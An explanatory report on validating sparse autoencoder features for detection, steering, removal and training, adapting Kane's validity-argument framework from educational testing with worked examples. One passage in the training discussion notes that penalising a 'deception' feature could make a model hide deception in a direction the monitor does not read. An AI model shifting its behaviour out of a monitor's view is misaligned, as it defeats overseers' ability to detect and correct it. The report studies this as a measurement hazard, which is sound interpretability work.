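# Validating interpretability features for uses beyond the purpose they were trained for

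## What sparse autoencoder features are and what they get used for

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into parts that people can interpret, called features. Researchers originally aimed to find out what a language model represents as it processes a text. They now also use features to flag content, change what a model writes, remove knowledge from it and shape its training. Validating a feature for one of these further uses means gathering evidence that it can do the new job. Because of how SAEs are trained, evidence that people can interpret the feature is not enough.

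### Activations and neurons

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, that list has 512 numbers. SAE researchers often take the activation from the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

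Single neurons are poor units for interpreting a language model, although they are the obvious choice, because one neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is usually called "polysemantic".

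A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that the model represents more things than it has numbers available. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) takes this as its starting point. A list of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If each thing gets its own direction, and only a few things are present at once, the overlaps cause little interference. However, each neuron then takes part in many directions, which makes individual neurons harder to interpret. Superposition is widely used as an explanation but remains a hypothesis.

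### How an SAE works

If superposition holds, the task is to find the directions. An SAE does it in two steps. The encoder works out how strongly each of a large set of units, the latents, fires on an activation x:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the direction that latent i reads and cᵢ is a learned offset. Taking the maximum with zero means that a latent either fires or stays silent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions that the firing latents write, each in proportion to its value:

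x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The constant b is also learned, and the whole set of latents is the dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over a large sample of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures the gap between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total amount of firing and is weighted by λ. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this version on a commercial model. The penalty multiplies each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the values tiny and the directions very long. Newer designs still aim for accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but they enforce sparsity in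 other ways, such as fixing how many latents may fire at once.

A small example with three latents and the two-number activation (3, 4) illustrates the trade-off. Let the decoder directions be the unit vectors d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), with b = 0 and λ = 0.2. Suppose the encoder sets the first two latents to zero and the third to 4.5. The rebuilt activation is 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6), which is off by (0.3, 0.4). The squared error is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, the penalty is 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9, and the loss is 1.15.

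A different encoder could fire the first two latents at 3 and 4. That reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the penalty is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, so the loss is higher. Training therefore favours the single latent, despite its worse reconstruction. It also won't raise that latent all the way to 5, where the error would be zero, because the loss is lowest at 4.9. Templeton and colleagues count this systematic underestimate, called shrinkage, among the real weaknesses of the method.

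Actual dictionaries are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model of early 2024. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on a given token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

### How latents get their labels

Training a sparse autoencoder produces numbered units with no names. Here, a latent is the unit, and a feature is the latent together with the label people give it. Much of the literature calls the unit itself a feature, but keeping the two separate is useful because a label can be wrong while the unit stays the same.

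The simplest way to label a latent is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and look for what they have in common. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this method MaxAct. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated this by having GPT-4 describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2, and Cunningham and colleagues applied the same procedure to SAE latents.

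To test a label, the procedure gives a language model the label and some text that was not used to write it, and the model predicts how strongly the latent will fire at each token. The automated interpretability score is the correlation between those predictions and the real values. It is 1 when the label predicts the firing pattern perfectly and near 0 when the label doesn't help predict it.

A label can read well and still predict a latent's firing poorly. Cunningham and colleagues print the results for the first five latents of one dictionary, a fairer sample than a hand-picked set. The label "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. The best of the five, a label about the number 5 with weaker firing on personal names, scored 0.57.

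A label also depends on which passages the labelling model sees. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) showed a labelling model 40 short passages for each latent. Labels based only on the latent's strongest activations were precise but often failed to cover weaker ones, while sampling from all activation levels made some labels too broad to be informative. They also argue that the older score measures the wrong thing. Because a latent is inactive on almost all text, a good label should distinguish the passages that activate it from those that do not. Their replacement tests include detection, in which a model uses the label to judge whether whole passages activate the latent, and fuzzing, in which it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that do.

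### What training never measures

Neither term of the loss measures whether latents are meaningful. People hope sparsity will make them readable, because if only a few latents fire at a time, perhaps each one will stand for one thing. There is decent evidence for this. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons and found that descriptions of the latents predicted their firing considerably better than descriptions of the neurons did. They also found that dictionaries with a lower loss tended to be easier to interpret. But they call the loss "only a proxy", and a different sparsity penalty improved their training metrics while making the features less interpretable, for reasons they could not identify.

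The standard loss doesn't measure how changing a latent affects the model's output, because it depends only on activations from one layer. If two language models were identical up to that layer and different after it, the same training run would produce the same dictionary for both, even though raising a given latent might make one model write about bridges and leave the other's output unchanged. Templeton and colleagues make the related point that a feature could respond consistently to something and still have no function.

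The usual label scores do not fill this gap, because they too measure only what makes a latent fire. OpenAI's announcement of the GPT-2 work lists this as a limitation, with the example of a neuron active on full stops that could be preparing a capital letter for the next word or counting sentences. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier findings that such scores poorly predict what happens when someone intervenes on a neuron, and they propose a separate score for interventions. One latent they describe makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that fires it has no simple description. Other researchers label latents by listing the words that a decoder direction makes more likely, and Shu and colleagues report that such labels look more promising for controlling a model.

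### From explanation to control

Steering, which means changing a model's output by altering a feature while the model runs, has two common recipes. The first adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the activation:

x′ = x + αdᵢ

The second clamps the latent, that is, fixes it at a chosen value v. The SAE encodes the activation, someone overwrites fᵢ with v, and the decoder rebuilds the result. Feeding that rebuilt activation straight to the next layer would also throw away everything the SAE had failed to capture, so the recipe first records the reconstruction error, r = x − x̂, and adds it back at the end:

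x′ = x̂(with fᵢ set to v) + r = x + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ

The right-hand side shows that clamping a latent also adds a multiple of its direction, but the multiple depends on how strongly the latent already fires. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general form of this expression. In the small example above, clamping the silent first latent at 10 turns (3, 4) into (13, 4), as adding ten times its direction would. If the latent were already at 10, clamping it there would change nothing, while adding ten times its direction would raise it to 20.

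Both formulas write with the decoder direction, but a feature's label usually comes from text that activates the encoder. Cunningham and colleagues forced the two directions to be identical, but in most later SAEs they can differ. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats the encoder as a detector and the decoder as a generator. A label based on what activates the encoder is therefore a guess about what the decoder direction does, and it needs to be tested.

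Steering entered SAE research as a way to check feature labels. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted interpretable features from a one-layer model. When the Anthropic team moved to Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, they used steering to test whether their labels matched what the features did inside the model, and they wrote that better steering was not the goal. One feature in the largest dictionary fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on images of it. When the team clamped this feature at ten times its highest value on the training text, the model described itself as the bridge.

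Anthropic then put the altered model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would suggest paying the bridge toll when asked how to spend ten dollars, and when asked for a love story, it would write about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. On the same page, Anthropic hoped that turning safety-related features up or down could help make models safer. Within days, a method used to test an explanation of a feature had also been proposed as a way to control models.

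The demonstration is strong evidence that the latent has an effect in line with its label, but much weaker evidence that it offers useful control. The replies brought up the bridge whether or not it was relevant, and the latent was set to a value far outside the range it reaches on its own. Templeton and colleagues report that interesting results usually needed values outside that range, and that values around a hundred times the maximum typically made the model produce nonsense.

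### Five uses, in order of demand

Explaining what a model represents is the least demanding use of a feature. It mainly requires that the labelled thing is present when the latent fires. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on a misspelt variable name in Python. Templeton and colleagues found that it also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. They labelled the latent "errors in code". They suspected that other latents covered other kinds of error, which would not invalidate the explanation.

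Any use of a latent beyond explanation is a reuse. The first is detection, where someone treats the latent's value as an alarm, for instance to catch answers that a source document does not support. For this use, the labelled thing must be present when the latent fires, and the latent must also fire whenever the labelled thing is present. Templeton and colleagues say that they had more difficulty measuring the second condition. A general latent can fail to fire on cases where a more specific one fires instead.

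Steering depends on the causal claim that writing a feature's decoder direction into the activation produces the labelled change, at a strength that leaves the rest of the output usable. It does not strictly require the feature to be a good detector. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature can be useful for control even when the account of its role in the model is wrong. The five uses are therefore ranked roughly by difficulty, and a harder use does not necessarily include the requirements of the easier ones.

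Removing information is harder because it requires showing that the information is gone. The simplest method is ablation, which sets the latent to zero. In the small example, ablating the third latent turns (3, 4) into (0.3, 0.4). This remainder was in the reconstruction error, and it points in exactly the direction that was meant to be removed. A real model may also hold the same information in other latents or other layers. Someone who removes dangerous knowledge needs it to stay inaccessible under untested prompts and after attempts to teach it back to the model. Other uses of removal are less demanding. One project in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues removes language identity from text embeddings so that a search can match documents across languages, and it succeeds if the search improves.

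The most demanding use of features is as a training signal, where they help determine what a new or updated model learns. The survey's examples are pretraining built around SAE concepts and using features to choose data for fine-tuning. Steering's effects end when it stops, but training changes the model's weights, and therefore the activations that the SAE was trained to represent. If the feature's value is part of the objective, its label also has to remain accurate under optimisation. For example, training that penalises a "deception" feature can lower the feature's value by making the model less deceptive, or by moving deception to a direction that the latent does not detect.

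## How educational measurement judges a test put to a new use

Good tests are expensive to build, so schools and employers have long looked for further uses for them. A school that uses a maths test to sort students into courses could also use it to decide who graduates or which teachers get a bonus. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations for education research, psychology and educational measurement publish jointly, contains the rule for such cases. If someone uses a test in a way that nobody has validated, "it is incumbent on the user to justify the new use", with new evidence if necessary. This is Standard 1.4 in the 1999 edition, which the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003) reproduces.

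The 2014 edition keeps the rule's number but changes its wording. The user must now justify "the new interpretation for that use" and give a rationale as well as any new evidence. The change fits the edition's first chapter, *Validity*, which defines validity as how well theory and evidence support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. Under this definition, a test is neither valid nor invalid by itself, and the associations call the phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect.

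They define it this way because one score can support different claims. A college that admits students on a maths score assumes high scorers will cope with college work. A school that awards diplomas on the same score assumes high scorers have mastered a curriculum, and a school that uses it to place students in courses assumes they will benefit from their course. Evidence for one of these assumptions may be irrelevant to the others.

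A new user can still draw on existing evidence, but the associations leave it to professional judgement how far that evidence applies. In employment testing, for example, the correlation between a test and job performance varies a lot from one workplace to the next, but researchers who pooled many studies found that in some fields much of this variation came from small samples and other statistical artefacts. A firm can then rely on earlier studies, provided that there are many of them and they cover jobs like its own. A small local study could even mislead it. But the firm is putting the test to the same use in a new place, and a new purpose is usually a bigger change.

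### From correlation to argument

In the first half of the twentieth century, validity mostly meant correlation. If scores on a clerical test correlated with later ratings of clerical work, the test was valid for predicting those ratings. The psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote in 1946 that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates". On this view, validating a test for a new use requires only a new correlation. Cizek quotes Guilford's line in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* to show how far the field has moved since.

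This works only if there is a sound measure to correlate the test scores with. Supervisors' ratings might partly reflect who gets on with the supervisor, and for a quality like anxiety there is no universally accepted outside measure. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed treating the attribute a test is meant to measure, which they called a construct, like part of a scientific theory. Researchers predict what the construct should and shouldn't be related to, and then check. If people with high anxiety scores are also anxious in a range of everyday settings, and their scores fall after a treatment that works, both the test and the theory gain support. If the predictions fail, the test or the theory could be wrong.

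For decades afterwards, testers treated content validity, criterion validity and construct validity as separate kinds. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, combined them in a 1989 handbook chapter that Shepard, in *Evaluating Test Validity*, calls a landmark. Messick defined validity as "an integrated evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory support the "inferences and actions" that people base on scores. Because the definition included actions, it covered how a test is used and the consequences of that use. In practice, though, almost any evidence could be relevant to such a broad judgement, and testers had little guidance on what to collect first or when they had enough.

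### Kane's four inferences

Michael Kane's solution was to write the reasoning down. In Kane (2013), *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, the work has two parts. The first is an interpretation/use argument, which lays out every step from a person's answers to the conclusion or decision that someone wants to base on them. The second is a validity argument, which evaluates those steps. Each step depends on a warrant, an assumption that permits it. The usual chain has four steps:

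| Inference | Step | Warrant | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | From answers to a score | The scoring rule suits the task, and markers apply it accurately and consistently | Essay markers give credit for neat handwriting |
| Generalization | From this score to the expected score on other tasks of the same kind | The test has enough tasks, and they represent the whole range | A short test happens to contain the topics that one student revised |
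| Extrapolation | From performance on the test to performance outside it | The test draws on the skills that matter outside it, and on little else | Long word problems make a maths test partly a test of reading |
| Decision | From a level of skill to an action | Acting on the scores has the intended result at an acceptable cost | A remedial class leaves its students no better off |

Kane compares the steps to the spans of a bridge. If one span is down, nobody can cross, however solid the others are, so it makes little sense to keep adding evidence for a step that few people doubt. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to the framework for medical educators, recommends concentrating on the most questionable assumptions and treats the decision as the most important inference. This is difficult because evidence on generalization is often the easiest to get. Anyone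 with test results can calculate how consistent they are, but finding out whether a decision helped people takes a separate study.

Under this approach, stronger claims also need more evidence. Reporting that a student answered 30 of 40 questions correctly requires little more than a sound answer key, but predicting that the student will do better in one course than in another requires evidence for every inference in the chain.

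### Five sources of evidence

Kane's inferences are the claims that need support. The associations' list in *Validity* covers the places where a tester can look for it:

- Test content: do the questions cover the skills that the claim is about? Subject experts usually judge this.
- Response processes: do students reason about the problems, or do they follow a memorised routine that works only on these questions?
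- Internal structure: do the questions relate to one another as they should if the test measures one skill, or several distinct ones?
- Relations to other variables: do scores go up and down with other measures of the same skill, and less closely with measures of different skills? Do they predict the outcome of interest?
- Consequences: do the promised benefits appear, and do any side effects point to a flaw in what the test measures?

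The associations do not require all five kinds of evidence for every use. A school that only wants to predict algebra grades does not have to show that the test covers a particular curriculum. But strong evidence for one part of an argument does not support the other parts. An employer who finds an excellent correlation between test scores and job ratings still has to ask whether the ratings are good and whether the test suits the full range of applicants.

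The associations warn that test content suited to one purpose may not suit another. A test that compares achievement across states can properly include material that some schools never teach, because policymakers may want to know about the gap. If one of those schools used the same test to decide who graduates, it would penalise students for not knowing material it never taught them.

### A placement test used to judge teachers

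Suppose a school gives its incoming students a 40-question test of arithmetic and simple equations. Students who score 24 or more start algebra, and the rest take a preparatory course first. Some years later, the district proposes giving the same test again in June and using the results to rate its maths teachers. The associations mention almost exactly this case in *Validity*. They write that evidence for using a test to place students in courses does not justify inferring that the test is valid for evaluating teachers. Kane's chain helps show where the problem lies.

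The scoring warrant mostly carries over, since the answer key is as good as before. But the district needs a rule for combining a class's scores into one number, including how to treat a student who arrives in March. It also needs to know who supervises the test, because teachers now have a reason to help their students with the answers.

The generalization warrant carries over only in part. For placement, the concern is how much a student's score would change with a different set of questions. Testers usually start from the reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects consistent differences between students rather than chance. If scores have a standard deviation of 6 points and a reliability of 0.91, the typical error in one student's score is

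6 × √(1 − 0.91) = 1.8 points

A student who scored 25 could therefore easily have fallen below the cut-off with other questions. Averaging over a class of 25 students makes this kind of error much smaller, but a teacher's rating also depends on which students happened to be in the class. Suppose the district rates teachers by how much their students improve, and that improvement varies between students with a standard deviation of 5 points. The class average then has a typical error of 5/√25 = 1 point, and the difference between two class averages has one of √2, or about 1.4 points. Two equally good teachers would end up at least 2 points apart about one time in six.

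The reliability of 0.91 concerns students and questions, so it can't be used to judge the teacher ratings. The calculation is also optimistic because it treats students as independent, when one disruptive classmate can hold back the whole class. The district would need several years of results for each teacher to find out how stable the ratings are.

The extrapolation warrant fails more seriously. Placement relies on the claim that the tested skills prepare a student for algebra, which can be supported by a comparison with the algebra syllabus and by later grades. When the test is used to rate teachers, the claim is that the results reflect the quality of teaching. Suppose the algebra class averaged 28 in September and 31 in June, while the preparatory class went from 18 to 26. The algebra teacher would rate higher on the June averages, but the placement test had put the stronger students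 in that class. Rating by improvement would favour the preparatory teacher, whose course covers what is on the test, while the algebra teacher spent the year on material the test leaves out.

Neither number isolates the effect of teaching. The district could get closer by comparing teachers of the same course using a test that matches what they taught, ideally after assigning students to them at random. It could also check whether the ratings agree with independent observations of lessons.

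The decision warrant needs entirely new evidence. Even the original use may have had less support than it seemed, because placement assumes that students below the cut-off learn more if they take the preparatory course first. Shepard pointed out in 1993 that a correlation with later grades cannot show this. If low scorers average 50 on a later exam whichever course they take, and high scorers average 80, the test predicts exam results well but placement does not improve them. The associations give a similar example in which a school district uses a readiness test to keep low-scoring children out of kindergarten. The test may accurately predict who will struggle there, but those children might gain the most from attending.

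Rating teachers involves different assumptions, for instance that bonuses or dismissals based on the ratings will improve teaching. The placement evidence is irrelevant to that assumption. The new use also requires checking for new side effects, because testing some subjects can lead teachers to neglect others, and pressure to raise scores can raise them without a matching gain in skill.

### Should validity cover use at all?

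Some theorists think the associations and Kane have stretched the word "validity" too far. *The Concept of Validity* (2004), by Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden, makes the most radical objection. It argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature is real and makes mercury expand. Whether a hospital uses the reading well is a separate question. On this view, validity is a property of the test, so the test does not have to be validated again for each use.

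This definition excludes some measures that Guilford's allows. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but shoe size does not measure reading ability. The definition is also hard to satisfy. Mathematics achievement may not be a single attribute that causes a student's answers. It could just be a summary of many skills that a curriculum happens to group together, though it can still help decide who is ready for algebra.

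Cizek objects on different grounds in a 2015 article, which separates what test scores mean from whether anyone should use them for a particular purpose. Evidence that a biology test closely matches the curriculum would not settle whether diplomas should depend on it. If requiring the test for a diploma caused more students to drop out, that would not show that it measured biology poorly. Cizek considers the integrated judgement that Messick wanted impossible because neither kind of evidence can make up for a lack of the other, and he adds that nobody has ever produced one. He would keep "validity" for the meaning of scores and justify a use through a separate inquiry, with methods from programme evaluation, into consequences, costs, fairness and alternatives to testing.

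He allows for exceptions. In an experiment that the psychologist Robert Guion described in 1980, men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line. The workers stood very close to the line, which suited people with shorter arms, and men did worse on average. The men's higher failure rate was a consequence of the test, and it showed that the test of packing speed was partly measuring arm length.

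In 2009, Kane had already answered the proposal to separate the evaluation of interpretations from the evaluation of uses, in a passage that Cizek quotes. Kane pointed out that the associations have placed both under validity. The field could move some of this evaluation to another heading, he argued, but it would then have to rewrite much of its standard advice. Cizek responds that it should, just as astronomers had to rewrite their textbooks after Copernicus. Kane's reply is more about convenience than logic, and I would not expect it to persuade anyone who thinks a definition of validity that covers both is incoherent.

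His framework offers a better answer to Borsboom. A claim that an attribute causes the scores becomes a step in the argument and needs causal evidence, which isn't needed if the claim is only that a student can solve problems of a certain kind. Borsboom's definition then describes one ambitious interpretation among many. Borsboom has objected that such a framework could back any interpretation with any kind of evidence, and so has little to do with measurement in particular.

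Shepard's *Evaluating test validity* (2016) defends the associations' definition of validity, in which interpretation and use belong together. The argument has continued since. In the Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* (2022), Scott Marion describes a lively public session with Cizek and their long-standing disagreements, particularly about consequences.

This dispute matters less to someone putting a test to a new use than its tone suggests. Under either position, the district has the same work to do before it rates a teacher. The associations count a bad consequence against validity only when it comes from a flaw in what the scores measure. If a hiring test rejects more people from one group because it demands reading skills that the job doesn't need, that is a validity problem. An employer whose applicants merely find the test intrusive has a reason to reconsider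 using it, but the scores mean what they did before. Cizek, who disagrees with the associations about consequences, still calls evidence about what scores mean "necessary but insufficient" for any use.

They differ more on whether a score keeps its meaning when its use changes. If it does, evidence about its meaning needs to be collected only once. In the teacher example the meaning clearly changes, because a score that was used to describe a student is now used to describe a teacher. Cizek's scheme can handle this, since he asks for separate validation of each intended interpretation, but only if the district notices that it has changed the interpretation as well as the use.

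### Validity theory in machine learning

AI researchers have begun to apply these ideas to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to score and rank models. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), Hanna Wallach and colleagues argue for defining a concept explicitly before building an instrument to measure it, so that people can dispute the definition separately from the scores. In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim an evaluator wants to make and ask what evidence would support it.

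Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt Kane's approach most directly. They treat models as the test takers and the benchmark's examples as the questions, and they write the general form of an inference as

M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the conclusion. The benchmark supplies only the scores. The procedure is to state the intended conclusion, list the conditions under which it would follow, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The narrowed conclusion then goes through the same steps.

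They try this on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was for years the main benchmark in computer vision. Reported error rates in its annual challenge fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Researchers took this as progress on image classification in general, a conclusion that requires several inferences beyond the scores.

The first is generalization to new images of the same kind. When another team rebuilt the ImageNet test set using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Extrapolation to other image benchmarks shows a similar pattern. In one comparison of 16 models, the ImageNet ranking carried over almost perfectly to other classification tasks. Absolute scores, however, can drop sharply after small changes to the images.

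Freiesleben and Zezulka then add a step they call conceptualization, which Kane treats as part of extrapolation. It involves checking whether the benchmark captures what people mean by the task, and depends more on argument than on data. Roughly 20% of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label, but the benchmark accepts only one. To compensate, the challenge counted an answer as correct if the accepted label was among a model's five guesses. A model that guessed "miniature schnauzer" for a picture of one would get full marks even if its other guesses were "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan".

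They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not about how often a model will be wrong elsewhere. With this method, the same evidence that showed the original claim was too broad also showed which narrower claim was supported.

Low scores need the same care. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that used survey data from more than 4,200 families to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that these scores show life outcomes to be unpredictable only if the models were varied enough, there was enough data, and the survey measured the things that matter.

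Their final inference, like the last one in Kane's chain, is from performance to a decision. It holds if the decision rule reflects the actual costs and benefits, treats subgroups fairly and doesn't harm the wider system. A hospital that chose an image classifier by its ImageNet rank would still have to investigate all three conditions itself.

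## Stating the claim that a reused feature has to support

Kane's procedure starts with the claim and then turns to evidence. This step is easy to skip with features because the label already looks like a claim. Suppose a pharmacy runs a chatbot on an open-weight model, and an engineer finds a latent that fires on text such as "take 400 mg every six hours" and labels it "drug dosages". The pharmacy could have a pharmacist check every reply on which the latent fires. It could also turn the latent down so that the chatbot stops stating doses, try to remove the model's knowledge of doses, or penalise the latent while training the next version. The engineer can't tell from the statement "this latent represents drug dosages" which of these uses would work, or what result would count against the statement.

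A testable claim is more specific. Under Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for evaluating claims about the inner workings of neural networks, researchers should set the metric, threshold and dataset before they collect evidence. The claims for the alarm and for steering share a label but need different experiments. For the alarm, the pharmacy might write that the latent will exceed 0.5 on at least 95% of June's replies that state a dose, and that at most 5% of flags will be false. For steering, it might write that setting the latent to zero on 500 new questions about medicines will cut the share of replies that state a dose from 40% to below 5%, while pharmacists rate the replies to other questions as highly as before.

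Writing the numbers down first also guards against metric switching, where a researcher misses the threshold on one measure and then reports another. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* has a stricter procedure that requires researchers to register their prediction before anyone generates the test data.

The written claim should also list what nobody has tested. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Write a Verdict Statement* includes an example for a learned direction in GPT-2 Small. The direction has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with one in an attention head's weights, above the threshold of 0.70. The statement records this as a pass, then notes that nobody has ablated the direction and that there is no causal evidence.

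### The chain for a feature

Four links connect a latent's value to a decision:

| Link | Step | Warrant | An observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The latent fired, so the labelled concept is present | On the kind of text that people used to label it, the latent seldom fires without the concept | It also fires on "250 g of flour" |
| Transfer | The result on the tested text will hold on new text | The new text resembles the tested text in whatever affects the result | It stays silent on "two puffs each morning" |
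| Effect | Changing the latent changes behaviour as the label predicts | Later layers respond to the latent's decoder direction in line with the label | Turning it down makes the chatbot avoid all numbers |
| Action | The pharmacy should therefore use it | The benefits outweigh the costs, and no simpler method does as well | An instruction in the prompt works just as well |

Kane wrote about tests, and neither he nor the interpretability researchers cited here set out this chain. This report applies his method to produce the four links, their warrants and the table of uses below. The reading and transfer links cover his scoring, generalization and extrapolation steps, and the action link corresponds to his decision step. This report adds the effect link. Kane's framework can accommodate a causal step, but his usual chain doesn't include one about changing what the test measures.

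This addition breaks the chain in the middle, because the claim about effect doesn't follow from the claim about reading. Watching the latent provides evidence for reading, but evidence for the effect comes from changing it. Someone who wants an alarm can therefore go straight from transfer to action, while someone who wants to steer can start at the effect link.

Even when every link has evidence, the evidence may not fit together, for example when one team publishes a dictionary, another labels it and a third tests steering. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), which applies Kane's approach to AI evaluation, proposes comparing the end of one study with the start of the next, field by field. For the dosage latent, the fields would include the model, the SAE, the kind of text and the size of the change. Even if a label tested on web pages and a steering test at ten times the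 latent's usual maximum were both sound, the pharmacy would still not know what happens when it turns the latent down in a chat.

### Which links each use needs

| Use | Reading | Transfer | Effect | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Yes, and silence must also mean that the concept is absent | Yes, to the text that the alarm will meet | No | Catching cases is worth the false alarms |
| Steering | No, though a good label helps in choosing a latent | Yes, but for the effect: it must hold on new prompts | Yes, at a strength that leaves the output usable | The change is worth any side effects |
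| Removal | Yes, if labels decide which latents to remove | Yes, including to prompts that try to recover the information | Yes, and no usable copy may remain elsewhere in the model | Other knowledge survives |
| Training | Yes, and it must stay true while the model changes | Yes, to the model that comes out of training | Yes, in another form: lowering the latent's value through training must also change the behaviour | The new model is better overall |

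The training row applies to a feature whose value is part of the training objective. If someone uses the feature only to choose training examples, the first two links are much the same as for detection, and the main question is whether the chosen examples improve the model.

A latent can steer a concept that it doesn't detect. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, describes how this can happen in a small synthetic model that had to represent 32 concepts with 8 numbers. The model dropped 10 of the concepts and stored some of the others in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Adding a latent's decoder direction can produce one concept in such a pair, and subtracting it can produce the other. But a latent's value can't be negative, so it fires for only one of them. Bal found five pairs in which a latent never fired for a concept that it could steer precisely, so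 it would work well for controlling that concept but be useless for detecting it.

This was a toy model in which Bal knew the right answers. An audit of a published SAE for GPT-2 Small found matching latents for only 7 of 83 concepts, and one of the 7 had no causal effect in the test. The audit therefore gives little idea of how common the problem is in larger models.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, reach a similar ordering of uses by a different route. They ask how precisely a method has to separate the quantities inside a model for each task. Suppose a model tracks how much a reply is about dosage, d, and how formal it is, m, but a dictionary reports two mixtures of them:

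u = d + m and v = d − m

A linear classifier can still detect the dosage, because it recovers it as (u + v)/2. Steering through one latent, however, changes both dosage and formality. If the dosage d is 2 and the formality m is 1, then u = 3 and v = 1. Setting only u to zero gives d = 0.5 and m = −0.5, so the reply loses as much formality as dosage. Joshi and colleagues say that a method used for steering should at least separate the group of dimensions that carries the concept from everything else, and that editing a piece of knowledge requires separating the individual dimensions within that group. They don't list a requirement for training.

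### Why a good label supports only the early links

Label scores, including the one in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), measure only how well a label predicts when the feature fires. A high score supports the reading link and transfer to more text of the same kind, but customers' questions to a pharmacy may be a different kind. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which such scores were high even for random structure, so a high score should be compared with a random baseline.

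None of this is evidence for the effect link. Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question, and illustrate it with a model's refusals. The first question is whether some activations predict whether the model will refuse. The second is whether replacing those activations changes how often it refuses under the tested conditions. The third is whether a particular change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt. Evidence that answers one question doesn't establish an answer to the next. Label scores are evidence only about the first kind, because two latents can have the same firing pattern when only one of them affects the output.

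*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a simple example of perfect correlation with zero effect. An activation has two entries that are always equal on natural text, and the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first entry has a slope of 1, which predicts that raising that entry by one will raise the output by one, but raising it alone leaves the output unchanged.

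They then tested how much this matters in four real models, from GPT-2 to Gemma-2-9B, on tasks such as naming a country's capital and simple addition. They predicted whether ablating each selected latent would make the answer more or less likely, then ablated it. Among ablations that had any effect, a regression on the latent's activity correctly predicted the direction of the change in only 17–35% of cases, depending on the model. The gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the activation, was right in 91–97%.

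The regression did worse than a coin toss partly because it read only the last position in the prompt. It predicted no change for latents that fire only at earlier positions, and Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong. Even so, a latent with a strong statistical signal may have little causal effect. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the latent with the strongest signal hardly affected the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

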